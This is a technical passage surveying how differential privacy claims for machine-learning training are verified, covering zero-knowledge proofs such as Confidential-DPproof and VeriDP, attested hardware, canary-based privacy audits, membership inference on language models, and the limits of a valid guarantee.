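| Clipped sums are at most $C$ apart | NaN gets past clipping, or one record appears twice in a batch | The noise is too small or useless | Run the code on adjacent datasets with extreme values and repeated records |
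| Every record has an independent chance of selection at every step | The code shuffles | $\varepsilon$ of at least 11.0 instead of 4.6 in the example | Compare the batch sampler with the accountant's assumption |
| The noise has exactly the stated distribution | Floating-point sampling | Some outputs are possible on only one dataset | Use a verified discrete sampler and bound the rounding |
| Both use the same settings | Someone chose the settings by comparing private runs | $\varepsilon$ of about 5.7 instead of 2.5 in the example, even with a random number of runs | Keep a record of every run and how the winner was chosen |

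## Evidence that a particular model came from the proved algorithm

Suppose a company's training code has none of these faults. The company publishes a model file and states that this code produced it. Nobody can confirm that statement by examining the file.

An algorithm that always outputs the same parameters is perfectly private, while one that outputs those parameters only if Alice's record is in the data is not private at all. Both can produce the same file, so any test of that file must give the same result for both.

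DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise, which can take any value, so it could in principle output any parameters, including those that ordinary training produced. *Can we infer the presence of Differential Privacy in Deep Learning* (2023) looks for statistical traces of DP-SGD in a network's weights. If those traces were missing, that might reveal that a company had carelessly failed to apply DP-SGD, but a dishonest company could imitate them.

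Testing the training procedure from outside is not enough either. According to *Property Testing for Differential Privacy* (2018), verifying an $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ guarantee from outputs takes about $1/\delta^2$ runs on each dataset, which is ten billion runs at $\delta=10^{-5}$. A dishonest company can pass even that test by using a backdoor. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) describes a training service that checks a fixed part of each dataset for a valid digital signature, which only someone with a secret key can make. The service trains without privacy if the signature is there and runs the private algorithm otherwise, so an auditor without the key never sees the non-private behaviour. A company can hide the same kind of backdoor in a prediction service, which would then answer a signed query with the training data.

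### The privacy loss at one output

A single output does have a privacy loss, but only relative to a particular algorithm, dataset and person. Redberg and Wang (2021), in *Privately Publishable Per-instance Privacy*, define the loss at output $o$ as

$$\varepsilon(o)=\left|\ln\frac{p_D(o)}{p_{D'}(o)}\right| ,$$

where $D'$ is the dataset $D$ with that person added or removed, and $p$ is the probability density of the output. The $\varepsilon$ of pure DP bounds this quantity for all datasets, people and outputs, so the loss in a particular case may be much smaller.

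For example, suppose a hospital has 212 patients with a disease and releases that count with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 20. Bob is not one of the patients, and adding him would make the count 213. His privacy loss at an output $o$ is $|2o-425|/800$, which is 0 at 212.5 and 0.1 at 252.5. If the true count were 252, the loss at 252.5 would be 0. Nobody can calculate the loss from the output alone, because the loss also depends on the private count.

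For the same reason, publishing the loss can reveal the data. If the hospital releases 230.3 and tells Bob that his loss is 0.0445, he can solve the equation for the true count. The solutions are 212 and 247.6, and the count must be a whole number, so it is 212. Redberg and Wang, who study a method of training convex models, therefore publish noisy estimates of the losses.

The loss also doesn't show where a model came from, because anyone with the data can compute it for any parameters, including ones the algorithm never produced. Evidence of a model's origin has to come from its training run.

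### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A company can give evidence that a model came from the proved algorithm without revealing its data. It first makes a commitment to a value, which prevents it from changing the value later (the commitment is "binding") and prevents anyone else from seeing it (the commitment is "hiding"). The company then uses a zero-knowledge proof to convince a verifier that a certain computation on the committed values gave a certain result, without revealing anything else about those values. *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (2022) formally defines such proofs for private queries.

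One technique attaches a secret tag to every number. The auditor picks a secret number $\Delta$. For each private value $x$, a preliminary protocol gives the company a tag $M$ and the auditor a key $K$ such that

$$M=K+\Delta x .$$

The auditor does not learn $x$, and the company does not learn $K$ or $\Delta$. Here is a small example with $\Delta=7$:

| | Company's value $x$ | Company's tag $M$ | Auditor's key $K$ |
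|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 3 | 31 | 10 |
| Second number | 5 | 39 | 4 |
| Sum | 8 | 70 | 14 |

The company adds its values and tags, and the auditor adds the keys. The sum passes the check because $14+7\cdot8=70$. To pass off 9 as the sum, the company would need the tag 77, which it cannot work out without knowing $\Delta$. Real systems use numbers so large that a guess would almost certainly fail. Multiplication requires extra messages, but addition and multiplication are enough to express a whole training program as a "circuit".

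### Confidential-DPproof

Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential-DPproof*, used tags like these to build a zero-knowledge proof for DP-SGD. The company, or another institution with sensitive data, proves to an auditor that it trained its model correctly:

1. They agree on the circuit and its settings, including the clipping limit, noise multiplier, batch size and number of steps.
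2. The company commits to every training record.
3. The company commits to a random string $k$. Only then does the auditor choose a random string $r$ and send it with a signature. The seed for all the randomness is $s=k\oplus r$, which has a 1 wherever the two strings differ. If $k=1011$ and $r=0110$, then $s=1101$.
4. The company trains the model and proves that the circuit, run on the committed data and seed, outputs the committed model.
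5. The auditor calculates $\varepsilon$ from the settings with a public accountant.

Neither side can bias the seed, because the company fixed $k$ before it saw $r$ and the auditor chose $r$ without seeing $k$. The auditor never learns $s$, so it cannot subtract the noise.

In the fourth step, the circuit carries out every operation of DP-SGD, from clipping each gradient to updating the weights. If the company left even one long gradient unclipped, the tags would not match. To generate the noise, the circuit takes two uniform random numbers $u_1$ and $u_2$ from the seed and computes

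$$z_1=\sqrt{-2\ln u_1}\,\cos(2\pi u_2),\qquad z_2=\sqrt{-2\ln u_1}\,\sin(2\pi u_2),$$

which are two independent draws from a standard Gaussian.

Proving the training of a large network this way would take too long, so Shamsabadi and colleagues trained logistic regressions on features that a fixed program extracted from each image. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the model reached 91% accuracy after 225 steps, and the proof took about 100 hours. The 225 batches of 1,024 images required 230,400 gradients, which at about 1.46 seconds each would take 94 hours, nearly all of the proof time.

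The proof establishes that this circuit ran, but the reported $\varepsilon$ of 0.55 is for a slightly different algorithm. The circuit shuffles the data, while $\varepsilon$ was calculated for Poisson subsampling. Shamsabadi and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and write that Poisson subsampling would add little overhead. The reported $\varepsilon$ also appears not to match their stated adjacency relation, replace-one. With their settings, a standard RDP calculation gives about 0.54 under add/remove and would give roughly twice that under replace-one.

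### VeriDP

In Confidential-DPproof, only the auditor who took part can check the proof. In *VeriDP*, Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues (2026) designed a proof that anyone can check. The company arranges hashes of its records in a tree and publishes the single hash at the top. It can then use a short chain of hashes to prove that a record belongs to the dataset.

For each training step, the company proves that:

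1. it derived the seed from its committed string $k$ and the details of the step;
2. every record in the batch belongs to the committed dataset;
3. it computed, clipped and averaged the gradients correctly;
4. it generated the noise from the seed and updated the weights correctly;
5. the proof for the previous step is valid.

Because each proof covers the one before it, a verifier only has to check the last one, which is about 4 kilobytes and usually takes a few milliseconds to check. The circuit in Confidential-DPproof also covers every step, although Abdolmaleki and colleagues write that a company using that system could violate clipping in some steps without being detected.

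The table compares the experiments. The VeriDP runs were short, with 20 batches of 32 images each.

| System | Model | Dataset | Gradients proved | Accuracy | Reported $\varepsilon$ | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential-DPproof | Logistic regression, 4,096 features | CIFAR-10 | 230,400 | 91% | 0.55 | about 100 hours |
| Confidential-DPproof | Logistic regression, 3,969 features | MNIST | 225,280 | 98% | 0.74 | about 100 hours |
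| VeriDP | Network, 101,770 parameters | MNIST | 640 | not reported | 2.92 | 53 seconds |
| VeriDP | Network, 421,642 parameters | MNIST | 640 | not reported | 2.92 | 218 seconds |
| VeriDP | ResNet18, 11.2 million parameters | CIFAR-10 | 640 | not reported | 2.92 | 86 minutes |

Proving one pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with ResNet18 would take nearly five days on the single processor core used in the test, at about 8.3 seconds per image. Faster proofs are probably possible, since *zkDL* (2023) proves non-private training of a 10-million-parameter network in under a second per batch of 64, with software written for graphics processors (GPUs).

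The missing accuracy figures matter because VeriDP, as specified, adds noise of standard deviation $\sigma C$ to the average gradient instead of the sum. For batches of 32, that is 32 times as much noise as in standard DP-SGD. The extra noise doesn't weaken privacy, but it could make the model useless.

VeriDP's seed is easier to manipulate than the earlier system's. The company calculates it as

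$$s=k\oplus H(\text{commitment to }k,\ \text{details of the step}),$$

where $H$ is a public hash function. No auditor contributes to it, so the company can try a thousand values of $k$ in private, train with each, and publish only the commitment that led to the best model. It needs to produce the expensive proof only once. Abdolmaleki and colleagues suggest including public randomness that nobody can predict, which would make this harder.

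The paper describes batch selection as verifiable, but the checks it lists establish only that each record belongs to the dataset, not that the company picked it at random. A company could put Alice's record in every batch, which would raise her total Rényi loss at order 2 from 0.0065 to 62.5 in the earlier thousand-step example.

The noise is also only approximately Gaussian, because the circuit uses fixed-point arithmetic and a table of 256 angles for the sine and cosine. Abdolmaleki and colleagues' argument that this error adds a negligible amount to $\delta$ fails as stated. It relies on the noise being close to a Gaussian in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. But noise with finitely many possible values is at distance 1 from a continuous Gaussian, however fine the rounding. Bell and colleagues avoid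 the problem by using discrete Gaussian noise and including its truncation error in $\delta$.

### Checking the solution instead of every step

Bell and colleagues also found a proof for convex models that takes much less computation. The company trains in phases, and each phase adds a penalty for moving the weights far from the previous phase's result. The penalized loss has a single lowest point, and a short gradient means that the weights are close to that point. The verifier can therefore ignore how the company found the weights and check only that the gradient is short and that the company added enough noise to hide both the remaining distance to the lowest point and the effect of any one record.

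Each phase uses a separate part of the data, so the proof needs only one gradient per record. For a logistic regression on MNIST's 60,000 images, the proof took about 3 hours on a laptop. This is faster than 100 hours partly because it used 784 pixels per image instead of 3,969 features. With 3,969 features, the gradients alone would take about 14 hours. The method doesn't apply to training a whole neural network, whose loss can have many low points, but it could cover the last layer.

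### Attested hardware and training logs

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a faster alternative for large models. It is a protected area of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the computer, including the operating system. The processor signs a hash of the program's code so a remote auditor can check which program is running. This process, called attestation, relies on trust in the chip's manufacturer instead of a mathematical proof.

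Most TEEs are on CPUs, which are slow at training, and older GPUs have none. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) therefore has an untrusted GPU compute the average clipped gradient, while the TEE adds the noise and updates the weights. After receiving each average, the TEE secretly decides, with probability 10%, to check it by recomputing it. Fine-tuning the language models GPT-2 and RoBERTa this way took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than ordinary private training. Training entirely inside the TEE would have taken 8 to 9.2 times as long.

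If the GPU falsifies 50 steps, the TEE detects it with probability $1-0.9^{50}$, or 99.5%. But it misses a single falsified step 90% of the time, and one step can be enough to expose a person. The TEE rejects any average longer than $C$, but a dishonest GPU can still submit a vector of length $C$ in one direction if Alice's record is present and in the opposite direction if it is absent. These two averages are $2C$ apart, while with a batch size of 1,000 and $\sigma=1$, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of only $C/1000$. Anyone who saw that update could therefore tell whether Alice was in the data.

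Ge and colleagues estimate that if $M$ of $T$ steps are dishonest in the worst possible way, $\varepsilon$ grows by a factor of about

$$\sqrt{1+\frac{M}{T}(4N^2-1)}$$

for a dataset of $N$ records, which can reach the hundreds. They argue that a company would have little reason to do this, because exposing one person does not make the model more accurate. They also tested attacks that do aim for accuracy. With up to 60 dishonest steps, these attacks did not measurably increase the success of membership inference. That supports their argument about incentives, but it is not a privacy guarantee. Their analysis also leaves out side channels, such as timing differences that could reveal which step the TEE is about to check.

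A company could instead let an independent inspector read its training logs and rerun some of the steps, which would require the data and the noise values. Shamsabadi and colleagues point out that revealing the randomness invalidates the DP guarantee. If the noisy sum in an update is 3.2 and the logged noise is 2.9, the inspector knows that the clipped gradients added up to exactly 0.3. Without the noise values, the inspector cannot check that the company added the right noise. The company could also have altered the logs or left out some of its runs.

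| Evidence | What the public has to trust, besides the code |
|---|---|
| Confidential-DPproof | The cryptography, and the auditor who took part |
| VeriDP | The cryptography, and that the company did not select its seed or batches |
| Attested hardware | The chip's manufacturer, the absence of side channels, and the company's conduct in unchecked steps |
| Log inspection | The inspector, and that the logs are genuine and complete |

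### Combining the two proofs

A proof in a program logic can show that a program $P$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-private for every pair of adjacent datasets. A run proof can show that a company knows a dataset and a seed that both match its commitments and for which $P$ outputs the model $w$. If both proofs are about the same $P$ and the seed was random, then $w$ is an output of a private algorithm.

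So far, the programs are not the same. Sato's machine-checked theorem is the closest match for DP-SGD, but it differs from both circuits:

| | Sato's theorem | Confidential-DPproof | VeriDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batches | Poisson subsampling | Shuffled | Members checked, random selection not checked |
| Noise | One draw per example | One draw per batch, added to the sum | One draw per batch, added to the average |
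| Numbers | Real numbers | Floating point | Fixed point |

To close this gap, someone would have to prove either that the circuit itself, including its rounding, is private or that it behaves like the program in the theorem.

Even if the program that ran is the one that was proved private, the decision to publish the model could reveal private data. A company could run the program and produce a valid run proof, but publish the model only if Alice's record is in the data. Publication would then reveal that her record is there. To prevent this, the company would have to commit to publishing before it trains, or make the decision part of the private algorithm.

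The two proofs together also leave several other facts about the model unproved:

- Whether the committed records are genuine and separate. Some may be duplicates. *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* (2024) treats the authenticity of the inputs as a further property to prove.
- Whether the company mixed the records together before committing to them. If it subtracted the dataset's average from every record, one person's data would affect all of them, and clipping each gradient would no longer limit that person's influence to $C$.
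- Whether the starting point was private. A feature extractor or a set of initial weights may already contain information from the same records.
- How the company chose the settings. Bell and colleagues leave open how to verify private tuning efficiently.
- Whether the company trained other models on the same data. Two models with $\varepsilon=0.55$ each can have a total of 1.1, and because commitments hide their contents, an outsider may not be able to tell that two of them contain the same records.
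- Whether the noise stayed secret. The company knows the seed in both cryptographic systems, and in the hardware system the TEE sends the GPU the seed for each step's noise. If the company leaks those seeds, anyone who also has the intermediate models can subtract the noise.
- Whether the company's service uses the certified model. Users who can only send queries cannot compare its parameters with the commitment, and the service could contain the backdoor described above.

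## Measuring what a trained model reveals

A privacy proof gives an upper limit on how well any attacker can tell whether a record was in the training data. A privacy auditor finds a lower limit by attacking the training procedure and measuring how often the attack succeeds. If the lower limit is above the proved $\varepsilon$, the proof does not hold for the code. If it is far below, either the procedure leaks less than the proof allows or a better attack exists.

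### One audit, step by step

Most audits of DP-SGD use a canary, a planted record that should be easy to detect, such as a blank image or a photograph with the wrong label. The auditor then does the following:

1. Train 1,000 models on a dataset without the canary and 1,000 on the same dataset with it, using fresh randomness each time.
2. Measure each model's loss on the canary, which tends to be lower if the model trained on it.
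3. Choose a cutoff, using a separate set of models, and guess "present" whenever the loss is below it.
4. Count the guesses to estimate the true and false positive rates.

Rearranging the bound on membership inference, $\mathrm{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR}+\delta$, and allowing for sampling error in both rates gives

$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\ln\frac{\mathrm{TPR}_{\text{low}}-\delta}{\mathrm{FPR}_{\text{high}}},$$

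where the subscripts mark the lower and upper confidence bounds. Suppose the auditor guesses "present" for 400 of the models with the canary and 20 of those without it. The raw rates, 0.4 and 0.02, suggest an $\varepsilon$ of at least 3.0. The 95% confidence bounds are 0.374 and 0.029, so the audit certifies only 2.6.

The number of runs limits the $\varepsilon$ that this method can certify. If none of the 1,000 models without the canary produces a false positive, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.003, since $(1-0.003)^{1000}\approx0.05$. Even a perfect attack therefore cannot certify an $\varepsilon$ above $\ln(1/0.003)\approx5.8$. Ten times as many runs raise this limit by only 2.3, and certifying an $\varepsilon$ of 10 takes about 66,000 runs with no false positives.

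Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, get past the ceiling by assuming that the two output distributions are as hard to tell apart as two Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and centres $\mu$ apart. The error rates then give a lower bound on $\mu$,

$$\mu\ge\Phi^{-1}(1-\mathrm{FPR}_{\text{high}})-\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{FNR}_{\text{high}}),$$

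where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. A second formula converts $\mu$ into $\varepsilon$ for a chosen $\delta$:

$$\delta=\Phi\Bigl(-\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}+\frac{\mu}{2}\Bigr)-e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi\Bigl(-\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}-\frac{\mu}{2}\Bigr).$$

In the example, $\mu$ is at least 1.57, and $\varepsilon$ at $\delta=10^{-5}$ comes out at about 7.5 instead of 2.6. The auditor has observed only common events and uses the formula to extrapolate to rare ones. In one test, Nasr and colleagues needed 100 million observations for a tight estimate without the assumption and 1,000 with it.

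The assumption holds exactly for a single release with Gaussian noise. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, show that it can fail when training uses sampled batches or when the auditor sees only the final model. In their counterexample, a procedure draws a random number, adds the record's contribution only if that number is positive, and then adds noise. With the record, the output distribution is an even mixture of two Gaussians, and no single $\mu$ describes how it differs from the distribution without the record.

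Many auditors also choose the cutoff using the same models they count, a shortcut that Nasr and colleagues acknowledge makes the resulting bound "technically not valid". For a network trained on handwritten digits at a proved $\varepsilon$ of 10, Modi and colleagues report an audited value of 3.71 from 400 models with both shortcuts. Without them, the same audit certifies between 0.07 and 0.67, depending on how many models the auditor sets aside for choosing the cutoff. Most of the published values below rely on these shortcuts, so they are better read as estimates than as certified bounds.

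### Auditing with a single run

Training a large language model 2,000 times to audit it is impractical. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) introduced an audit that tests many canaries in a single run. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, trains the model, and guesses which canaries were included. The auditor may decline to guess about a canary when the evidence is weak.

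With $\delta=0$, an attacker who starts from even odds has at most an $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ chance of guessing correctly whether a canary was in the training data. If the auditor gets 80 of 100 guesses right, the 95% lower bound on the success rate is 72%, which corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.96.

The method saves much computation but gives looser bounds, partly because of the shape of Gaussian noise. A Gaussian release with $\varepsilon=10$ at $\delta=10^{-5}$ has $\mu=2$. Even the best attacker, guessing about every canary, is right only 84% of the time, which the formula above converts to $\varepsilon=1.7$. The rest of the privacy loss lies in rare outputs that a single run may not produce. According to *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026), later one-run audits get somewhat tighter bounds by using the whole curve of error rates instead of one $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ pair.

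Canaries can also interfere with one another. An auditor who controls gradients can easily limit this. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026), for example, gives each canary its own coordinate of the gradient. Canaries that are ordinary images are not separated this way. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) adjusts their pixels by computing how each change would affect the audit after training. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) compares these canaries with its own design on CIFAR-10. At a proved $\varepsilon$ of 10, both do clearly better than random or mislabelled images, but the paper's own canaries give lower bounds on $\varepsilon$ of only about 0.7 to 1.0. At a proved $\varepsilon$ of 1, every kind of canary gives a bound close to zero.

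### What the attacker can see

The usual proof for DP-SGD covers an attacker who sees the noisy gradient at every step and chooses the canary's gradient directly. Nasr and colleagues gave their auditor the same powers. Their canary gradient is $C$ in one coordinate and 0 elsewhere. Apart from small contributions by other records, that coordinate of the noisy sum is Gaussian with mean $C$ when the canary is included and mean 0 when it is not. This is the worst case in the proof. Two training runs are enough for the audit because every step gives a new observation.

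This audit gave an $\varepsilon$ of 5.80 with standard confidence intervals and 7.09 with a Bayesian method on CIFAR-10, where the proved $\varepsilon$ was 8. Better accounting therefore could not lower the proved value much for this attacker.

A weaker attacker can plant a training example but not a gradient. In federated learning, where many devices train a shared model, a participant might plant an example and also see every update. With this attacker, Nasr and colleagues still obtained nearly tight estimates for proved values below 10 on one type of network, but much looser estimates on a simpler type.

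The results change much more when the attacker sees only the final model. With 1,000 models trained with the canary and 1,000 without, the estimated $\varepsilon$ was about 1.6, compared with a proved $\varepsilon$ of 8. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, improved on such audits by choosing the model's initial weights, since the proof holds for any initial weights. They first trained the model without privacy on similar data, so that ordinary images had small gradients and the canary stood out. On the digits, five passes of pre-training halved the average gradient length and raised the audited $\varepsilon$ from 3.41 to 6.48.

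| What the attacker controls and sees | Source | Proved $\varepsilon$ | Audited $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gradient; every step | Nasr and colleagues | 8 | 5.80 to 7.09 (CIFAR-10) |
| A training image; final model | Nasr and colleagues | 8 | about 1.6 (CIFAR-10) |
| A training image; final model | Annamalai and De Cristofaro | 10 | 3.41 (digits), 0.69 (CIFAR-10) |
| A training image and the initial weights; final model | Annamalai and De Cristofaro | 10 | 6.48 (digits), 4.96 (CIFAR-10) |
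| Many training images; one final model | *Detectability without Interference* | 10 | about 0.7 to 1.0 (CIFAR-10) |

Annamalai and De Cristofaro used the whole dataset at every step, so their results do not show how tight the proof is for training with sampled batches.

Some attackers see only a model's answers. Modi and colleagues reproduced an attack that has a model label 18 shifted and flipped copies of an image. A model that has memorized the image tends to label more of them correctly. Against HAMP, a defence that disguises the model's confidence and has no privacy proof, the attack detected 28.5% of canaries at a false positive rate of 0.1%. *SnapAudit* (2025) applies the general audit procedure to language models that answer questions using private examples in their prompts.

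### Hiding the intermediate models

*The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) points out that real attackers rarely see the intermediate models. Whether hiding them improves the guarantee depends on the loss function and how often training uses a record.

Suppose a model has one parameter, and each training step adds noise with standard deviation $s$. Training uses Alice's record only in the first step, where it shifts the parameter by $s$. Someone who sees the model after that step must distinguish two Gaussians with $\mu=1$, which gives $\varepsilon\approx4.4$ at $\delta=10^{-5}$. After 100 steps, the accumulated noise has standard deviation $10s$. If the later steps do not enlarge the shift, $\mu$ is at most 0.1 for someone who sees only the final model, and $\varepsilon$ is at most about 0.34. Researchers call this reduction privacy amplification by iteration.

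The argument requires that a training step never move two starting points further apart. *Mitigating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* (2025) states the standard condition for this, which is that the loss is convex and smooth and the step size is small enough. The earlier stability proof uses the same condition.

If each step also shrinks distances, hiding the intermediate models improves privacy even for a record that training uses at every step. Suppose each step multiplies the distance between two starting points by 0.9, and Alice's record shifts the parameter by $s$ at every step. Composition over 1,000 steps gives $\mu=\sqrt{1000}\approx32$, but for the final model alone $\mu$ never exceeds $\sqrt{19}\approx4.4$. *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)* (2022) extends such bounds to training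 with random batches.

For neural networks, whose losses are not convex, the privacy benefit of hiding the intermediate models can disappear. In *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024) audited final models using a sequence of gradients fixed before training. If the record contributes $C$ to the same coordinate at each of $T$ steps, its total contribution is $TC$, while the noise's standard deviation grows only to $\sigma C\sqrt T$. The ratio is $\sqrt T/\sigma$, the same ratio that composition gives for an observer who sees every step.

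When the record entered only some of the steps and batches were large relative to the noise, Cebere and colleagues matched the proved bound by also designing the loss function. They could not match it with small batches, which they consider strong evidence that secrecy helps there, though less than it does for convex losses.

No theorem can promise this benefit for every loss function, because *It's Our Loss* (2024) constructs a non-convex loss for which the standard bound is tight even if only the final model is public. Theorems for narrower classes of loss functions remain possible. *Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States* (2025) cites a 2025 paper, *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD Without Convexity and Smoothness*. Cebere and colleagues object that an earlier non-convex result makes an unrealistic demand of large networks, because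 it requires the parameters to be confined to a bounded region or shrunk strongly.

A guarantee that depends on secrecy can also stop holding after training. *Differentially Private Neural Network Training Under the Hidden State Assumption* (2024) presents a method with such a guarantee and warns that the guarantee does not cover systems that expose saved checkpoints.

### A filter that defeats the audits

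In August 2026, Modi and colleagues published a version of DP-SGD that filters its training data. After each pass, it scores every record, usually by the largest entry in its gradient, and drops the highest-scoring few in each class. Over 100 passes, it drops about 8% of the digits and 10% of CIFAR-10.

Coupling the two runs shows that the filter does not change the proved $\varepsilon$. Once the runs have equal noisy gradients, they have the same model, so every record they share gets the same score. Suppose the scores are 9, 4 and 2 in run 1, and run 2 lacks the record that scored 9. If the filter drops the highest-scoring record from each run, 4 and 2 remain in run 1 and only 2 remains in run 2, so the datasets still differ by one record. The argument would fail if the filter compared each record with the average gradient, because an extra record changes the average and could change every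 other score. The algorithm divides by $qN$, so its add/remove guarantee has the flaw that Wang and colleagues analysed.

The table gives audited values at a proved $\varepsilon$ of 10. ClipBKD is a canary that points in the direction where the training images vary least.

| Canary | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Blank image, digits | 3.71 | 0 |
| Wrong label, digits | 2.45 | 0.69 |
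| ClipBKD, CIFAR-10 | 2.93 | 0 |
| 500 wrong labels, CIFAR-10, single-run audit | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in these tests. In three of the other comparisons, the audited value rose slightly with the filter, which Modi and colleagues think may be due to chance.

They offer two explanations for the low values. The filtered algorithm may leak less than the theory predicts, or current audits may be unable to detect what it leaks.

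Some evidence suggests that the reduction is real. Once the filter drops a record, that record has no further direct influence on training, so dropping an outlier early should reduce what the model reveals about it. Modi and colleagues also tried to design an image that would evade the filter, but it dropped their best attempts after about 17 of the 100 passes on average. When they audited the other training images, none leaked nearly as much as the canary had without the filter.

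However, auditors choose canaries for their unusual gradients, which the filter is designed to detect. Modi and colleagues exploited this by planting 500 gradients of size 1 and 600 of size 5/6 in the opposite direction. The two groups cancel until the filter removes the larger gradients and exposes the rest. The audited $\varepsilon$ for the whole group rose from 4.43 without the filter to 27.26 with it. This doesn't contradict the proved $\varepsilon$ of 10, which applies to one record rather than 1,100. Modi and colleagues could not reproduce the attack by planting images instead of gradients.

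Both explanations are probably right, for different records. The filter seems to protect outliers that it catches early, although much of the measured improvement depends on the statistical shortcuts. Under the stricter method, the result for the blank digit falls only from a value between 0.07 and 0.67 to 0. But differential privacy has to hold for every dataset, including one in which many records have equally large gradients. The filter cannot drop them all, so a worst-case record can remain, and its leakage to the strongest attacker may be close to the proved bound.

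The filter also protects unusual people by excluding them. In a test where minority groups made up 0.5% of each class, it removed every member of those groups.

### Attacks on language models

Outsiders who attack a finished language model cannot retrain it with and without a canary. They usually compare texts from its training data with texts from elsewhere, and this comparison can mislead if the two sets differ in topic, date or style. For example, *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports an attack with an AUC of 0.938 on a collection of recorded speech. The AUC is the probability that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member. A "blind" classifier that used only the sound of the recordings, not the model, had an AUC of 0.998.

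*CheckMIABench* avoids this problem by using the Pythia models, which were trained on data in a known random order. It takes a model partway through its first pass over the data and compares texts from before and after that point. No AUC was significantly above 0.5 at any size from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, but on the smallest model one attack detected 2.5 times as many members as guessing would at a 1% false positive rate.

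*Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) reports a much higher average AUC, 0.873 across six language models. Interpreting that figure as memorization requires knowing how well a blind classifier does on the same texts. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, measures blind performance with a classifier that looks only at which words a text contains.

Auditors who control the training can detect much more by planting canaries. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on data that included canaries sampled from a smaller model. When each canary appeared ten times, the audit reached the highest value it could measure.

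The same work tested DP-SGD with a noise multiplier of only 1/256. At a 25% false positive rate, the attack detected more than 75% of members only for the sampled canaries. Those rates imply an $\varepsilon$ of about 1.1 before any allowance for sampling error. In standard DP-SGD, a single step on the canary with so little noise has $\mu=256$, which gives no meaningful protection, so the attack detected only a tiny part of the privacy loss the proof would allow.

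### Refuting a privacy claim

Audits are most useful for finding errors in code. Nasr and colleagues planted three errors in DP-SGD code with a claimed $\varepsilon$ of 1.27 per step. When the code clipped the average gradient instead of each example's gradient, their audit gave an $\varepsilon$ above 35. It also detected a random number generator with only 100 possible seeds, and noise that was slightly too small, which raised the true $\varepsilon$ to 1.57. These tests included the canary in every batch, so they would miss a fault in how the code selects batches.

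An audit result above the claimed $\varepsilon$ refutes the claim only if the statistics are sound and the auditor has counted every attempt. In one of Annamalai and De Cristofaro's experiments, the highest of five audit results was 1.37, although the proved $\varepsilon$ was 1. They attribute this to chance, since the five results varied by about 0.4.

A failed attack proves much less, because it tests only one canary, one dataset and one way of guessing. It can also miss a rare failure. Suppose a program trains correctly 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise publishes the canary. The program violates every guarantee with $\delta=10^{-5}$, because it publishes the canary with probability 0.001 if the canary is in the data and 0 if it is not.

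An auditor who trains 1,000 models with the canary has a 37% chance of never seeing the failure. If the failure occurs once, and the attack guesses "present" only then, the lower confidence bound on the true positive rate is about 0.00005. That is far below the upper bound of 0.003 on the false positive rate, so the audit's lower bound on $\varepsilon$ is still 0. A derivation in a relational logic would have to cover the faulty branch, so it could not establish the claimed $\delta$.

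## What a valid guarantee leaves unprotected

Even if a company's theorem, code and training run are all correct, its model can still disclose information about people in the training data. How much the guarantee limits this depends on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and what counts as one unit of data. The guarantee does not limit what the model would have disclosed about a person without training on that person's data.

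### What an observer can conclude

Under pure DP, seeing the model can multiply an observer's odds that a record was in the training data by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. A prior belief of 50% can therefore rise to at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, the same limit that single-run audits rely on. The table also shows the limit for a prior belief of 1%, and the limit on guessing a random six-digit number that appears only in that record.

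| $\varepsilon$ | Belief, starting from 50% | Belief, starting from 1% | Chance of guessing the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% | 1.1 in a million |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% | 2.7 in a million |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% | 7.4 in a million |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% | 0.3% |

A positive $\delta$ means that these limits on belief can fail for some outputs. Choose an $\varepsilon'$ slightly above $\varepsilon$, and let $B$ be the set of outputs that are more than $e^{\varepsilon'}$ times as likely with the record as without it. Applying the DP inequality to $B$, with probabilities for the run that includes the record, gives

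$$\Pr[B]\le e^{\varepsilon-\varepsilon'}\Pr[B]+\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Pr[B]\le\frac{\delta}{1-e^{-(\varepsilon'-\varepsilon)}} .$$

With $\varepsilon=2$ and $\varepsilon'=2.1$, an observer who starts out 50% sure ends up at most 89% sure, except with probability about $10.5\,\delta$. In those cases the observer may become certain.

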